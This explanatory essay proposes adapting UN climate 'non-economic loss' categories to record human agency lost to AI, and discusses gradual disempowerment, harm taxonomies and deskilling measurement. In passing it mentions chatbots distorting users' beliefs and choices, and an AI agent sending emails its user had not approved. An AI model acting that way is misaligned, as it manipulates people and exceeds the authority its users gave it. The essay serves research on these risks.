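# Using climate policy's non-economic loss categories to record human agency lost to AI

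## What non-economic loss means in climate policy, and why it might fit AI

Non-economic loss is a term from United Nations climate negotiations. It covers the loss of things that people value but do not commonly buy or sell, such as a landscape, a tradition or a human life. *Non-Economic Loss and Damage in the Context of Climate Change* (Serdeczny, Waters and Chan, 2016) explains the term with an imaginary island that rising seas make uninhabitable. The islanders move, abandoning their houses, fields and fishing grounds, and for a year or two they earn less. Then they find work in the new place and learn new trades, and some of them do well. Anyone who compares income per head before and after the move may conclude that the islanders are better off. But they have lost the landscape they lived in, the traditions that went with fishing there, their old ways of knowing the sea and the land,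 and perhaps their sense of who they are.

Something similar happened in Fiji. *Economic and non-economic loss and damage* (van Schie, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) reports that a relocation project there dismissed the value people attached to their homes and customary land, and that they were still deeply affected several years later.

People now hand a growing share of their work and decisions to AI systems, and output may rise as they do, as the islanders' income did. If they also lose skill, independent judgement or control over their institutions, could an assessor record those losses with the categories and methods that climate negotiators developed for lost homelands?

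### What counts as loss and damage

Non-economic loss is one part of a larger category, loss and damage. Fankhauser, Dietz and Gradwell (2014), in *Non-economic losses in the context of the UNFCCC work programme*, place it within the total cost of climate change. (The UNFCCC is the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty that governs the talks.) Countries pay to cut emissions, which is mitigation. They pay to adjust to the warming that happens anyway, which is adaptation. Loss and damage is the harm that remains after both:

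$$C = M + A + L_e + L_n$$

Here $C$ is the total cost, $M$ mitigation, $A$ adaptation, and $L_e$ and $L_n$ the economic and non-economic parts of the remaining harm. The equation sorts costs into kinds, but adding them up may not be possible. Fankhauser and colleagues think a single figure for $L_n$ would be very hard to produce.

Storms and droughts would hurt people even without climate change, so assessors have to measure loss and damage by comparison. Fankhauser and colleagues define it as the difference between the range of damage people would face without climate change and the range they face after climate change, mitigation and adaptation have all had their effect. The state without climate change is the baseline here. A baseline is what an assessor measures a loss against, usually what would have been the case without the cause in question.

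Negotiators use the term more loosely. Their 2013 decision on the subject also includes harm that adaptation could still prevent, and van Schie and colleagues point out that loss and damage has no official definition.

Economic losses are losses of goods and services that markets commonly trade, and they appear in national accounts. Non-economic losses are all other losses. When salt water ruins a field, the lost harvest is an economic loss, and the lost knowledge of how to tend that field is a non-economic one. United Nations University's *What is Non-Economic Loss and Damage and Why does it Matter?* gives a household example, in which an insurer pays for a flooded house but the pencil marks that showed the children's heights are gone.

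"Non-economic loss" is a poor name. Serdeczny and colleagues concede that it may mislead, since economists do have methods for valuing things that no market trades. Van Schie and colleagues, with Serdeczny among them, later called the split between economic and non-economic loss a false dichotomy. Cattle have a price, but for herding families in Burkina Faso who lost theirs to drought, the shame of no longer being independent pastoralists mattered more than the money. Non-economic losses can also cause economic ones. After a landslide in Nepal, untreated mental illness made people less able to work. Van Schie and colleagues still grant that the split drew attention to harms that researchers and officials had overlooked. It seems right to use it the same way with AI, as a reminder of what prices leave out, even though a translator whose skill fades may well lose wages too.

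### The eight types

Fankhauser and colleagues wrote their report as background for a UN technical paper, which has the same content. They sort non-economic losses into eight types under three headings. The examples below are theirs.

| Where the loss falls | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Life | The 2010 heatwave in Russia, which may have killed 55,000 people |
| Individuals | Health | Cholera epidemics that accompany unusually warm coastal and lake water |
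| Individuals | Human mobility | Plans to relocate the 2,000 inhabitants of the Carteret Islands in Papua New Guinea |
| Society | Territory | Farmland in the Nile Delta, 12–15 per cent of which the sea could flood or turn salty |
| Society | Cultural heritage | Historic houses in New Orleans that Hurricane Katrina damaged |
| Society | Indigenous and local knowledge | Saami reindeer herding, which suffers when mild winters keep the animals from lichen |
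| Environment | Biodiversity | Frogs in Costa Rica, which die of a fungus that warming has made more common |
| Environment | Ecosystem services | The shoreline protection that coral reefs provide |

Fankhauser and colleagues warn that the list is incomplete, and the UN has since lengthened it. The UNFCCC leaflet *An update to the technical paper on non-economic losses* and UNFCCC's *Non-Economic Losses* (2024) both include societal and cultural identity as a ninth type, under society. In the earlier paper, identity was only one of the reasons heritage and local knowledge mattered. This change is encouraging for anyone who wants to add to the list.

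The entry for human mobility is a problem because it mostly means displacement, which is something that happens to people rather than something they lose. Serdeczny and colleagues separate the item of loss, the valued thing that is gone, from the process that took it away. They ask what a displaced person loses, and the answers they find in the UN paper's text include security and agency, so agency already appears in the climate literature as something people can lose. It is also easy to confuse the process with the loss when discussing AI. Delegation, meaning handing an AI system a task or decision that a person or institution would otherwise have carried out, is a process. Someone who lets software sort their receipts has delegated a task but may have lost nothing they care about.

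### From an insurance claim to a UN work programme

In 1991 the Alliance of Small Island States, a negotiating group, proposed an international insurance pool to compensate low-lying countries for sea-level rise. The 1992 climate convention did not explicitly take up the idea. The term "loss and damage" entered the talks in Bali in 2007. Non-economic losses first appeared in a decision in Doha in 2012, where governments also asked for a technical paper on them.

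The UN published that paper, *Non-economic losses in the context of the work programme*, in October 2013. Later that year, the Warsaw conference set up the Warsaw International Mechanism, a body that gathers knowledge about loss and damage, coordinates the organisations working on it and promotes support for the countries affected. Article 8 of the 2015 Paris Agreement made loss and damage a permanent part of the treaty system and listed non-economic losses as an area for cooperation. An expert group on non-economic losses began work in 2021 and published an update of the technical paper in November 2024, partly to guide a new fund for responding to loss and damage.

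The update covers only some of the types: biodiversity and ecosystem services, territory and habitability, and cultural heritage. It reports that data and monitoring frameworks for biodiversity and ecosystem services are largely lacking. Climate policy therefore offers a fairly well-developed vocabulary for non-economic loss, but its measurement of that loss is much patchier.

### Three things people may lose to AI

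Agency is an umbrella term for the capability to act meaningfully in the world and to change it. Dividing it into three parts helps when assessing it. This working division is not part of climate policy, and the examples are invented.

*Unaided skill* is how well a person performs a task without AI assistance. For example, a paralegal has drafted every contract with an AI assistant for two years. When the service goes down one morning, she takes all day to draft a lease she used to finish before lunch, and she leaves out a clause.

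*Autonomy* is a person's ability to judge and choose according to their own values and reasons. A man asks a chatbot whether to accept a job in another city and does what it recommends. When his sister asks why he made that choice, he finds he can only repeat the chatbot's reasons.

*Institutional control* is the ability of an organisation or a public to understand, contest and reverse the decisions made in its name and, if necessary, to carry them out without AI. For example, a town's housing office has lost some of this control if it ranks applicants with an AI system and nobody there can explain the ranking to a family that appeals, or draw up another by hand.

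In all three cases the work got done, probably faster than before. The contracts went out, the man has a job, and the housing list exists. Each case would appear as a success in output statistics, much as the islanders' case did in the income figures.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) already includes "autonomy/agency loss", which it defines as the loss of an individual's, group's or organisation's ability to make informed decisions or pursue goals. An assessor can use this definition to identify lost agency, but it doesn't include a way to measure the loss or a baseline for comparison.

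*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorted 8,356 risk scenarios for AI agents in the workplace and put 1,782 of them, or 21.3 per cent, under capability erosion. About 97 per cent of those involved AI that assists a worker rather than replaces one. Because these are scenarios, the figures do not measure how often workers actually lose skills. They do suggest that employment statistics would miss this loss, because the worker in these scenarios still has the job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides evidence on autonomy from actual chatbot conversations. It found that interactions that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions became more common up to late 2025.

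### Gradual disempowerment

The larger worry behind these small cases is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces their work and participation, with no single catastrophic event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the concept as an alternative to the usual story in which AI systems seize control quickly.

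The argument starts with two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. People deliberately influence these systems by voting, boycotting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need human labour and thinking to run. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes has a motive to educate them and give them a say, and Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive. If AI does most of the work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their deliberate influence weakens too, since a striker whom software can replace has little leverage. Firms and governments that keep people involved anyway fall behind competitors that don't. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others, because economic power brings political and cultural influence. All of this can happen without any AI system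 plotting it, if people and institutions simply follow their local incentives.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. In relative disempowerment, they stay wealthy, perhaps wealthier than ever, and the economy looks healthy by the usual measures, but their share of influence shrinks. Relative disempowerment resembles the island story on the scale of a civilisation. One of their examples concerns a subject the climate categories also cover. Many Indigenous cultures in North America now produce more elaborate art and reach more people than before, yet remain marginal within modern states.

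The hypothesis is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kulveit and colleagues and of a related account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such scenarios commonly assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that heavy delegation may reduce human influence, but adds that anyone who calls the result permanent must explain why people could never regain their agency. That is a fair demand, and *Gradual Disempowerment* answers it with an argument about incentives but no measurements. An assessor can leave the dispute open, because the loss of the paralegal's skill and the housing office's control is worth recording even if the wider loss of influence stops well short of catastrophe.

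### Why a model built on events can miss it

Much formal risk assessment starts from events. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapt a method from nuclear power and aerospace in which analysts estimate how likely an adverse event is and how severe its consequences would be. In a nuclear plant they trace the sequences of failures that could end in damage to the reactor core. Reduced to its simplest form, the calculation is

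$$R = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

with $p_i$ the probability of event $i$ and $s_i$ its severity.

Suppose a benefits agency hands one more type of decision to an AI system every three months for five years. Each of the twenty handovers is certain to happen and has a severity close to zero, so an analyst who screens out trivial items drops them all. But after the twentieth, nobody on the staff can do the work any more. That harm comes from the whole series, so it is missing from the sum unless someone enters the series as a separate item.

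*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) traces pathways through which harm spreads across society. One covers gradual loss of control, which the paper describes as having no single responsible agent or defining event. This pathway runs from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people being unable to afford basic needs, which is absolute disempowerment. A society that grew rich while losing its say over decisions would not reach that final stage.

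Severity scales add a second difficulty. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks, including loss of human agency and autonomy. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these anchors may not be equivalent and experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. If so, the experts probably underrated the severity of losing agency.

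Climate policy had to deal with slow harm from early on. Loss and damage covers sea-level rise, desertification and soil that turns salty over decades, as well as cyclones, and an assessor can record a lost way of farming without naming the day it ended. This is the best reason to think the template might suit AI. A good reason for doubt is that the people who suffer climate losses rarely share in the benefits of burning fossil fuels, as Serdeczny and colleagues observe, whereas the paralegal chose her AI assistant and liked it.

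### What an assessor would have to do

As of December 2026, no published assessment appears to have applied climate policy's non-economic loss categories to AI, so any method for doing so would be new. Climate policy has some practice in using these categories, but the work on AI consists of a hypothesis about lost human agency and scattered measurements.

An assessor would first decide which of the climate categories carry over to AI and which items need names of their own. The next step is to measure skill, autonomy and institutional control separately, because a test of what the paralegal can do alone doesn't show whether a housing office can reverse a decision. The assessor also has to consider how people like the paralegal see the measured changes, since they will have chosen or welcomed some of them, and needs grounds for calling the rest losses. It makes sense to weigh the losses against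 one another only after these steps, first without money and then in money if someone has a use for the figure. The results could go into a loss register, a standing record of each item with its baseline, measurement, evidence and the testimony of those affected. Somebody also has to decide what the register is for, because supporting compensation requires stronger proof of cause than helping a hospital decide which skills its doctors should keep practising.

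## Choosing the categories of loss

A list of losses should contain only what people lost, and not the process that caused the loss, such as delegation. An assessor who visits the housing office, where nobody can explain how the AI system ranks applicants, might first record that "the office delegated its ranking to software". That entry describes what the office did, but not what anyone lost. Better entries would be the staff's ability to rank applicants by hand and the families' ability to get a ranking explained and corrected.

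Climate researchers have had this problem too, and not only with displacement. A 2013 report by Morrissey and Oliver-Smith lists "territory abandonment" as a loss, although its text describes what people lose by abandoning territory, such as social cohesion and traditional ways of life. Fankhauser and colleagues defend displacement as a loss in its own right. Being forced to leave home does seem bad even for someone who later gets back everything they owned. But that person has still lost their say over where they live, and an assessor can record that as the item lost.

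Keeping items and processes apart also prevents double counting. Serdeczny and colleagues describe how a flood leads to migration, migration breaks up social networks, and people without those networks become less secure. Social networks and security are items. Migration is the process that harms them, so an assessor who also recorded it would count the same harm again.

Sometimes a human decision does the damage. Floods endangered the Douala V district of Cameroon in 2015, but the threat to most of the homes came from officials, who announced that they would demolish them. Something similar could happen at a law firm that buys a drafting assistant and then stops hiring trainees. The software removes nobody's skill, but in ten years the firm may have no one who can draft a contract unaided. The item lost is the firm's supply of people with that skill, and the record should list both the purchase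 and the hiring freeze as causes.

### Where agency sits in the climate framework

Serdeczny and colleagues built a framework from nearly 30 items in three earlier reports. Fankhauser and colleagues took their items from published cases. Andrei, Rabbani and Khan (2015) held focus groups and interviews in south-west Bangladesh. Morrissey and Oliver-Smith drew on studies of forced displacement and, it seems, their own judgement. Their list includes a community's ability to solve problems collectively. The three lists overlap only partly. Academic training may explain some of the difference, since an anthropologist is more likely than an economist to treat identity as something people can lose. Whoever picks the AI categories will have similar blind spots.

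The framework sorts items by whether they are material and by why people value them. Something has intrinsic value if people value it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it serves a further goal.

| | Intrinsic value | Instrumental value |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Human life, meaningful places, cultural artefacts, biodiversity | Communal sites, ecosystem services, production sites (tentatively, since owners can often sell them) |
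| Non-material | Values that public debate treats as ends in themselves | Agency, identity |

Agency is in the bottom right cell. Serdeczny and colleagues classify it as instrumental because it promotes other objectives, including well-being. They take their definition from Bebbington, who drew on the economist Amartya Sen. The definition mainly emphasizes the capability to change the world. People who lose agency may get stuck in a vulnerable state in which one loss leads to the next.

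That classification matters little in climate policy but a great deal for AI. Suppose the housing office's system ranks families more fairly than the staff ever did and never breaks down. If control over the ranking mattered only as a means to fair rankings, the town would have lost nothing, and no loss of agency would be recorded wherever a machine performed well enough. Many residents would still object that a town should decide for itself who gets its houses. Climate practice can accommodate their view. *Assessing climate change-driven losses and damages* (Puig, 2023), a guide for policymakers, lists self-determination and sovereignty among the values at stake in climate losses. It counts something as a loss if people regard it as indispensable to their well-being and can find no substitute. Someone who cares about self-government will not accept competent management as a substitute.

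On the other hand, a lot of agency is only a means. Few people would miss being able to fill in a tax return by hand. Serdeczny and colleagues say that the distinction varies between cultures and that they do not want to prejudge it. Puig adds that one thing can have both kinds of value, as Iran's centuries-old Dezful bridge does, because it is heritage and people still cross it. It seems right to treat agency the same way. Interviewers can then use the perfect machine to ask people what they would still miss if the system never made a mistake and never went down. The paralegal might miss nothing about drafting leases, but might still miss being the person colleagues asked for advice.

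Skill and autonomy also need separate entries. According to *Who's in Charge?*, losing a skill disempowers someone only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to know what they value or to act on those values. A chatbot may also distort a person's decision while leaving their capacities intact. The man who took the job in another city might pass any test of reasoning and still have made a choice that wasn't really his.

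### Matching climate categories to AI losses

The pairings below are a proposal, and no climate body has endorsed them. The left column follows the UN's types of non-economic loss and adds social cohesion from other climate lists.

| Climate category | Possible AI loss | What carries over | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous and local knowledge | Tacit professional skill, which people have through practice and cannot fully put into words | People learn it beside someone who has it, and it fades when the work stops | Textbooks preserve part of it, and retraining may restore more |
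| Territory and sovereignty | Institutional control | A group loses power over its own affairs | The institution keeps its building and legal powers, and could cancel the contract |
| Societal and cultural identity | Occupational identity | Work, like land, can give people a sense of who they are | Trades come and go without AI, and a new one can bring a new identity |
| Human mobility | Autonomy | A person loses a say in the course of their life | Displaced people know they have moved, but someone whose judgement has narrowed may not notice |
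| Social cohesion | A group's ability to solve problems together | Members stop practising discussion and compromise | The members still live and work near one another |
| Life, health, biodiversity, ecosystem services | None that is a form of agency | – | – |

The knowledge category applies best to agency lost to AI. Serdeczny and colleagues give the example of Andean villagers, whose knowledge and stories grew up around particular glaciers over generations and mean much less to a city dweller. A ward nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse may depend on its setting in a similar way. But the nurse's skill isn't the inheritance of a people, and calling it "traditional knowledge" would give it moral weight that comes from Indigenous claims about land and colonisation. An assessor can record its loss in the same way without using that term.

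Territory fits less well. An islander whose land floods loses the place where the community's authority applied, but the housing office still has its address, budget and legal duties. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the pairing more plausible by arguing that people can lose control even if no AI system gains it, and that human control comes in degrees. So the assessor only has to show what the staff can no longer do, not that software has taken over the office.

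Pill (2022), who studied Dominica and Barbuda, proposed a category that fits occupational identity more closely than the UN's types of non-economic loss (NEL) do. The category, "life function", covers economic goods that someone needs for their livelihood and that also define them as a person. A fishing boat would be an obvious example, and a translator's practice could be another. Loss and Damage Collaboration's *Submission to Inform the UNFCCC's NELs Technical Paper 2023* (2023) quotes Pill's proposal as evidence that the UN's list is too short.

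*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* warns that AI agents which favour established solutions could reduce the variety of ideas in a profession over time. Pairing this with biodiversity, the last row, would compare it to the loss of a species, which adds nothing an assessor could use. It would be a loss of knowledge and can be recorded in that category.

The most serious mismatch between climate change and AI affects every row. Climate change reaches culture through physical things. Puig reports that the Shinto community around Lake Suwa in Japan is gradually losing Omiwatari, a ritual that depends on the lake freezing over. Serdeczny and colleagues say that climate change could not affect the non-material side of life at all without a connection to the material side. Courts may also look for that connection, as Alaska Natives found when a judge rejected their claim for lost culture after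 the Exxon Valdez oil spill.

AI can weaken people's skill and judgement without causing physical damage. The paralegal's desk and law books, for example, are unchanged. Puig recommends that climate assessors use weather records and disaster data to choose which places to study, but an assessor of AI's effects can't use those records to find where people have stopped thinking problems through. The lack of visible damage also makes it easier for a sceptic to say that nothing has been lost.

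The framework's category of communal sites, which covers places such as markets and religious sites where people maintain their social life and culture, offers a partial remedy. Workplaces have rough equivalents, such as trainee posts, weekly case meetings, and seats from which juniors can watch a senior deal with a client. An assessor can often use staff lists and diaries to date their disappearance. The disappearance doesn't prove that anyone has lost a skill, but it shows where to look.

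### What AI harm lists already name

AI researchers have their own lists, and most of the recent ones mention autonomy. The largest, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them into 24 subdomains. Subdomain 5.2, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. The possible results it lists are feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life and becoming "cognitively enfeebled".

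Under the rule for items, the ability to shape one's life is the item in this entry, and delegating key decisions is a process. Feeling disempowered is neither, since a person can feel that way without having lost any control, or lose control and feel fine. The repository also covers parts of the subject elsewhere, under overreliance (5.1) and false information (3.1), which both undermine autonomy.

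Subdomain 5.2 is broad enough to cover very different problems. *Unmitigated?* (2026) sorts large companies' statements about AI risk by the repository's subdomains. Its examples under 5.2 include an IBM warning that AI agents could affect people's ability to think critically and act independently, and a Salesforce warning that an AI system could send emails a sales manager hasn't approved. A new software setting might quickly close the manager's gap in supervision. Losing the ability to think critically is a much larger problem, and a loss register that put both in one row would be hard to use.

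Other lists divide the subject more finely. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, name more than 66 harms, with separate entries for an individual's loss of "control, agency, and choice" and for "loss of sovereign control". They also consider how long a harm lasts, whether it can be reversed and who suffers it, including communities and institutions. An assessor could copy those fields directly.

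*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* separates harms from their causes, much as the rule for items does. It makes autonomy one of nine main types of harm, although that type also includes identity theft and copyright loss. Of the eight other taxonomies it compared in 2024, only three cover autonomy. The subject has since become more prominent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists risks to human autonomy among the systemic risks of AI.

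*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* helps draw the boundary between skill and control. Of its 1,782 scenarios of capability erosion, 1,420 concern workers who stop questioning, checking or independently judging what an AI agent produces. A language model wrote the scenarios, but 45 workers rated a sample from their own occupations at 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility. An assessor who looked only for lost manual or technical skills could miss most of these losses.

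If the AI lists already name the loss, the climate template can still add a way to record harm that has no incident attached. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* points out that incident databases contain only harms that somebody noticed and made public, and nobody has a reason to report a skill that fades over six years. The template also turns a category of risk into a claim about particular people. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository couldn't capture how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks interact. A climate-style entry needs a baseline and an account of who valued the thing and why. "Loss of autonomy" becomes a claim that someone can check, such as "in 2023 four people in this office could explain a ranking to an applicant, and now none can".

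### Objections to the template

Van Schie and colleagues call the split between economic and non-economic loss a false dichotomy and show how one kind of loss can lead to the other. When floods destroyed rice crops in northern Bangladesh in 2022, people could no longer afford to show guests the full hospitality their society expects. Some could not pay for their children's schooling, which may lower the household's income for years. The Scottish Government's *Climate loss and damage* adds that affected communities rarely, if ever, see climate impacts as either economic or non-economic. *Cascading loss and loss risk multipliers amid a changing climate*, by Westoby, Clissold and colleagues, draws on the views of 42 Pacific Islander stakeholders and also warns against clean boundaries.

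A loss register needs one entry for the paralegal's skill, covering both her wages and everything else, with links to the losses that follow from it. Van Schie and colleagues recommend looking for "catalysts", meaning losses that trigger many others, and the loss of the law firm's trainee posts would be a good candidate. Their other recommendations, such as studies that follow people for years, may be more than a housing office can pay for. The split between economic and non-economic loss is still useful as a reminder to look for losses other than wages.

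Philosophers have a different complaint, that the UN's 2013 technical paper is wrong about what a loss is. McShane (2017), whom the Loss and Damage Collaboration quotes, objects that the paper considers only harms to people even though it lists the environment as a separate area of loss. The complaint also applies to losses that people suffer. If every loss is a fall in someone's well-being or an unmet preference, then a contented person has lost nothing. A town whose residents are happy with their software would have nothing to record, even if the families at the bottom of the list could no longer get the explanation the town owes them. A well-being score also has no obvious place for what a senior lawyer and a trainee owe each other.

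People should be able to record why a loss matters without translating their reasons into well-being. They can write that an item matters because someone had a right to it, or because a relationship depended on it. This makes entries harder to add up, which is a drawback if the aim is compensation. That difficulty matters less for an office deciding which skills and procedures to protect before it buys AI software.

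The hardest criticism to answer seems to be that outsiders write the lists. The Loss and Damage Collaboration argues that assessments with preset types of loss, often chosen by Western researchers, have overlooked much of what people experience. *Valuing a values-based approach for assessing loss and damage* reports that the losses people in Fiji found intolerable included burial grounds and foundation stones, which connect them to their ancestors. The category "cultural heritage" would cover a foundation stone, but an assessor using that category might never think to ask about one. Tschakert, Ellis and colleagues (2019), in *One thousand ways to experience loss*, reviewed cases from around the world and found that most accounts of lived experience with harm came from rich countries. Evidence on AI could easily be skewed in a similar way, towards doctors and programmers whom researchers can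 reach and away from call-centre staff.

So the assessor should ask people what they have lost before showing them any categories. Open questions will miss some losses, however. Islanders know that their burial ground is under water, but residents may not find out that they have lost the means to contest a decision until they try. After people have spoken for themselves, the assessor can use a list of categories to prompt them about losses they may have missed.

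### A fixed list or agreed rules

Tschakert and colleagues identified 20 categories of non-economic loss. Carbon Brief's *Loss and damage* lists human dignity, ways of knowing and "order in the world" among them. *Exploring climate-driven non-economic loss and damage in the Pacific Islands*, by McNamara, Westoby and Chandra, uses five categories. Four of them pair types from the UN's list: life with health, biodiversity with ecosystem services, mobility with territory, and heritage with Indigenous knowledge. The fifth combines sense of place with social cohesion.

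Puig prefers the five categories for public policy and considers comprehensive lists of little use, because people's values differ so much that a complete list would be too long to be practical. Even the five categories overlap. The loss of a culturally important species, for example, is a loss of both biodiversity and heritage. Puig advises settling such boundaries case by case, through an open process, and writing down what people agreed.

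A test with AI categories also suggests that a ready-made list can fail in use. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* had 26 workers each sort five workplace scenarios using three taxonomies. With the repository's taxonomy, 52 per cent of their answers fell into just one of its seven main categories, a broad one about system safety and failures. The researchers had a rival taxonomy to promote, but an assessor learns little from a category that takes half of all the answers.

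It makes sense to record lost agency under a few fixed headings, with short, agreed rules for what goes under each. Three of the headings could be unaided skill, autonomy and institutional control. A fourth would stay open for losses people raise that don't fit the others, which may well include occupational identity. Each entry would record something people had, rather than the process that took it, along with who valued it, in what way, and the baseline. If two entries overlap, a note would explain what each one covers.

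The register also needs a rule for losses that can be reversed. Puig reserves the word "loss" for harm that nobody can repair and calls the rest "damage", so a skill that returns after a month of practice would not count as a loss. The Loss and Damage Collaboration cites research in which people described some losses as reparable, but also quotes the point that repeated damage can end in loss, as when successive droughts eliminate a plant from a region. Skills may be lost the same way, with each year of disuse reparable until the last person who could teach the work retires. A register limited to irreparable losses would record the skill only when it was too late to save it. It seems better to enter the skill early and note how reversible the loss still is, as Khan and Prithula do for harms in general.

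The people who could lose the most may also have the least say in agreeing the rules. Puig suggests that a respected body, such as an elders' council or a religious congregation, can speak up for groups that an assessment would otherwise leave out. A union or a tenants' association could do this for AI. Puig also describes how an assessor can interview either everyone in one or two small communities or a representative sample from many. This choice affects how much the categories matter. An assessor who talks to all twelve people in a single housing office can let them name their own losses, but an audit body comparing forty offices needs the same categories in all of them.

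## Measuring lost skill

Unaided skill seems the easiest kind of agency to test, because an assessor can take the AI away and see what people do. The paralegal took such a test by accident when her drafting assistant went down and she spent a day on one lease. A loss register would need better evidence than that to show that the assistant had weakened her skills, because the lease may have been unusually difficult, or she may not have tried very hard while she expected the service to come back at any minute.

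### The skilling effect

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the quantity that an assessor should be after. Their "skilling effect" is how well people perform without assistance after using it repeatedly, minus how well they would have performed if they had never had it. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,Y_{it}(\mathbf{1}^{<t},0)-Y_{it}(\mathbf{0}^{\le t})\,\right]$$

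Here $N$ is the number of people and $Y_{it}$ is person $i$'s result on the case they handle at time $t$, such as whether a diagnosis was right. A one marks a case handled with assistance, and a zero marks a case handled without it. In the first term, the person had assistance on every case before $t$ and has none now. In the second, the person has never had any. A negative $\lambda_t$ suggests deskilling, while a positive one suggests that people retained something they learned from the tool.

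Output figures are closer to what Wang and Baiocchi call the global effect, which compares people who always have assistance with people who never do. A law firm can have a large positive global effect and a negative skilling effect in the same year if its staff produce contracts faster with assistance but become able to do less without it.

Nobody can observe both terms of the skilling effect for one person. There is no second version of the paralegal who never had an assistant. It is tempting to compare her with her own earlier results instead, but for a group of people that comparison gives

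$$\bar Y_t(\mathbf{1}^{<t},0)-\bar Y_1(0)=\lambda_t+\left[\,\bar Y_t(\mathbf{0}^{\le t})-\bar Y_1(0)\,\right]$$

where a bar means an average over the group. The bracket is the change that would have happened without any AI. People gain experience, their cases get harder or easier, and budgets shrink. Climate assessors have the same problem with storms that would have done some damage anyway. Unless the bracket is zero, a before-and-after comparison gives the wrong size for the skilling effect, and it can also give the wrong sign.

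Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning people by lottery. Some always have the AI, some never do, some start using it at staggered dates, and some lose it at staggered dates. The estimate of $\lambda_t$ is then the average result of those who have just lost the AI minus the average result of those who haven't had it yet. Few trials could produce such an estimate. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt at all with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a tool.

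The method assumes that the tool gives a single recommendation and doesn't change during the trial. Chatbots therefore fall outside its strict scope, although the definition still makes sense for them. The method also assumes that one person's assistance doesn't affect another person's work, which would be false in a law office where everyone copies from the same templates.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

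A skilling effect can be negative even if no one got worse. The invented scores below are for two groups of paralegals who take a drafting test out of 100.

| Group | Before AI | After a year with AI, tested without it | After a year without AI | Before-and-after change | Skilling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff | 80 | 68 | 80 | −12 | −12 |
| Trainees | 40 | 55 | 67 | +15 | −12 |

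Both groups end the year 12 points below where they would have been without AI. The experienced staff lost skill they already had. The trainees improved, but less than they otherwise would have, so a before-and-after comparison would make the AI appear to have helped them learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the skill people already have and the formation of new skill. A register should record the two losses separately, because a refresher course might help the experienced staff, whereas the trainees would need to be taught something for the first time. Distinguishing the losses requires both a score from before the AI was introduced and a comparison group.

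People may also score badly because they stop trying. Someone who could still draft the clause but gives up after five minutes has a problem with effort or persistence, which practice in drafting may not fix. A test can partly separate this problem from lost skill by counting how many tasks people attempt as well as how many they get right.

### Doctors who found fewer growths

The best-known field evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after four Polish centres introduced it for routine use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent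 of unassisted procedures (226 of 795) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) in the three months after.

That is a fall of 6 percentage points, or about 21 per cent of the starting rate. If it is real and the software caused it, then for every 1,000 patients who have an unassisted procedure, 60 fewer learn they have an adenoma. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 16 to 105 fewer per 1,000. This interval matches one calculated as if all 1,443 procedures were independent, but only 19 doctors performed them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

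*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that because the comparison is before-and-after, trends over time, seasonal variation or a change in the patients could explain the fall. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) collect the published objections in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become worse at seeing them.

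The adjusted results weaken the objection about patients. Without adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma after the software arrived were about 0.73 times the odds before. Statistical adjustment lowered the ratio to 0.69, so the differences the researchers could adjust for don't explain the fall. Differences they couldn't adjust for still might, particularly if doctors chose which patients to examine without the software.

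*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of what happens after AI software is removed. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. It counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure is quicker to record than adenoma detection but less well validated.

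| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

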